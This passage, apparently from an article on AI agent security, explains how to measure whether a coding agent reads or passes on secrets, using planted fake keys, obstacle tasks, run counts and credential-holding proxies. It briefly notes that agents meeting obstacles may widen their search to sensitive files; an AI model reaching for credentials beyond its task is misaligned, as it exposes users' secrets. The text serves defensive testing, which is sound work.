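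A developer can measure leaks into the model locally by extending Soldani's test, which asks the agent to read a made-up secret. The developer puts a unique fake key in each place a real one might be, such as a source file, a log and an environment variable, and gives the agent ordinary tasks instead. Searching the tool results then shows which keys reached the model, and searching the agent's commands, files and network requests shows which ones it passed on. Running the same tasks with and without a security control shows how the control changes both kinds of leak and the number of completed tasks. Some tasks should include a missing file or a blocked read, because an agent that never meets an obstacle may never widen its search.

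To distinguish a leak rate of 10% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards, such a test needs about 430 runs with the control and 430 without it. A control that leaks nothing in 100 runs could still have a true leak rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 runs without a leak.

A developer can avoid much of this testing for the most valuable credentials by keeping them off the agent's machine. Confirming that a key is absent takes one search of the machine, rather than the thousands of runs needed to check that a filter or a model will always handle it correctly. The proxy that holds the key still needs testing, including a check that it won't send the key to the wrong site.
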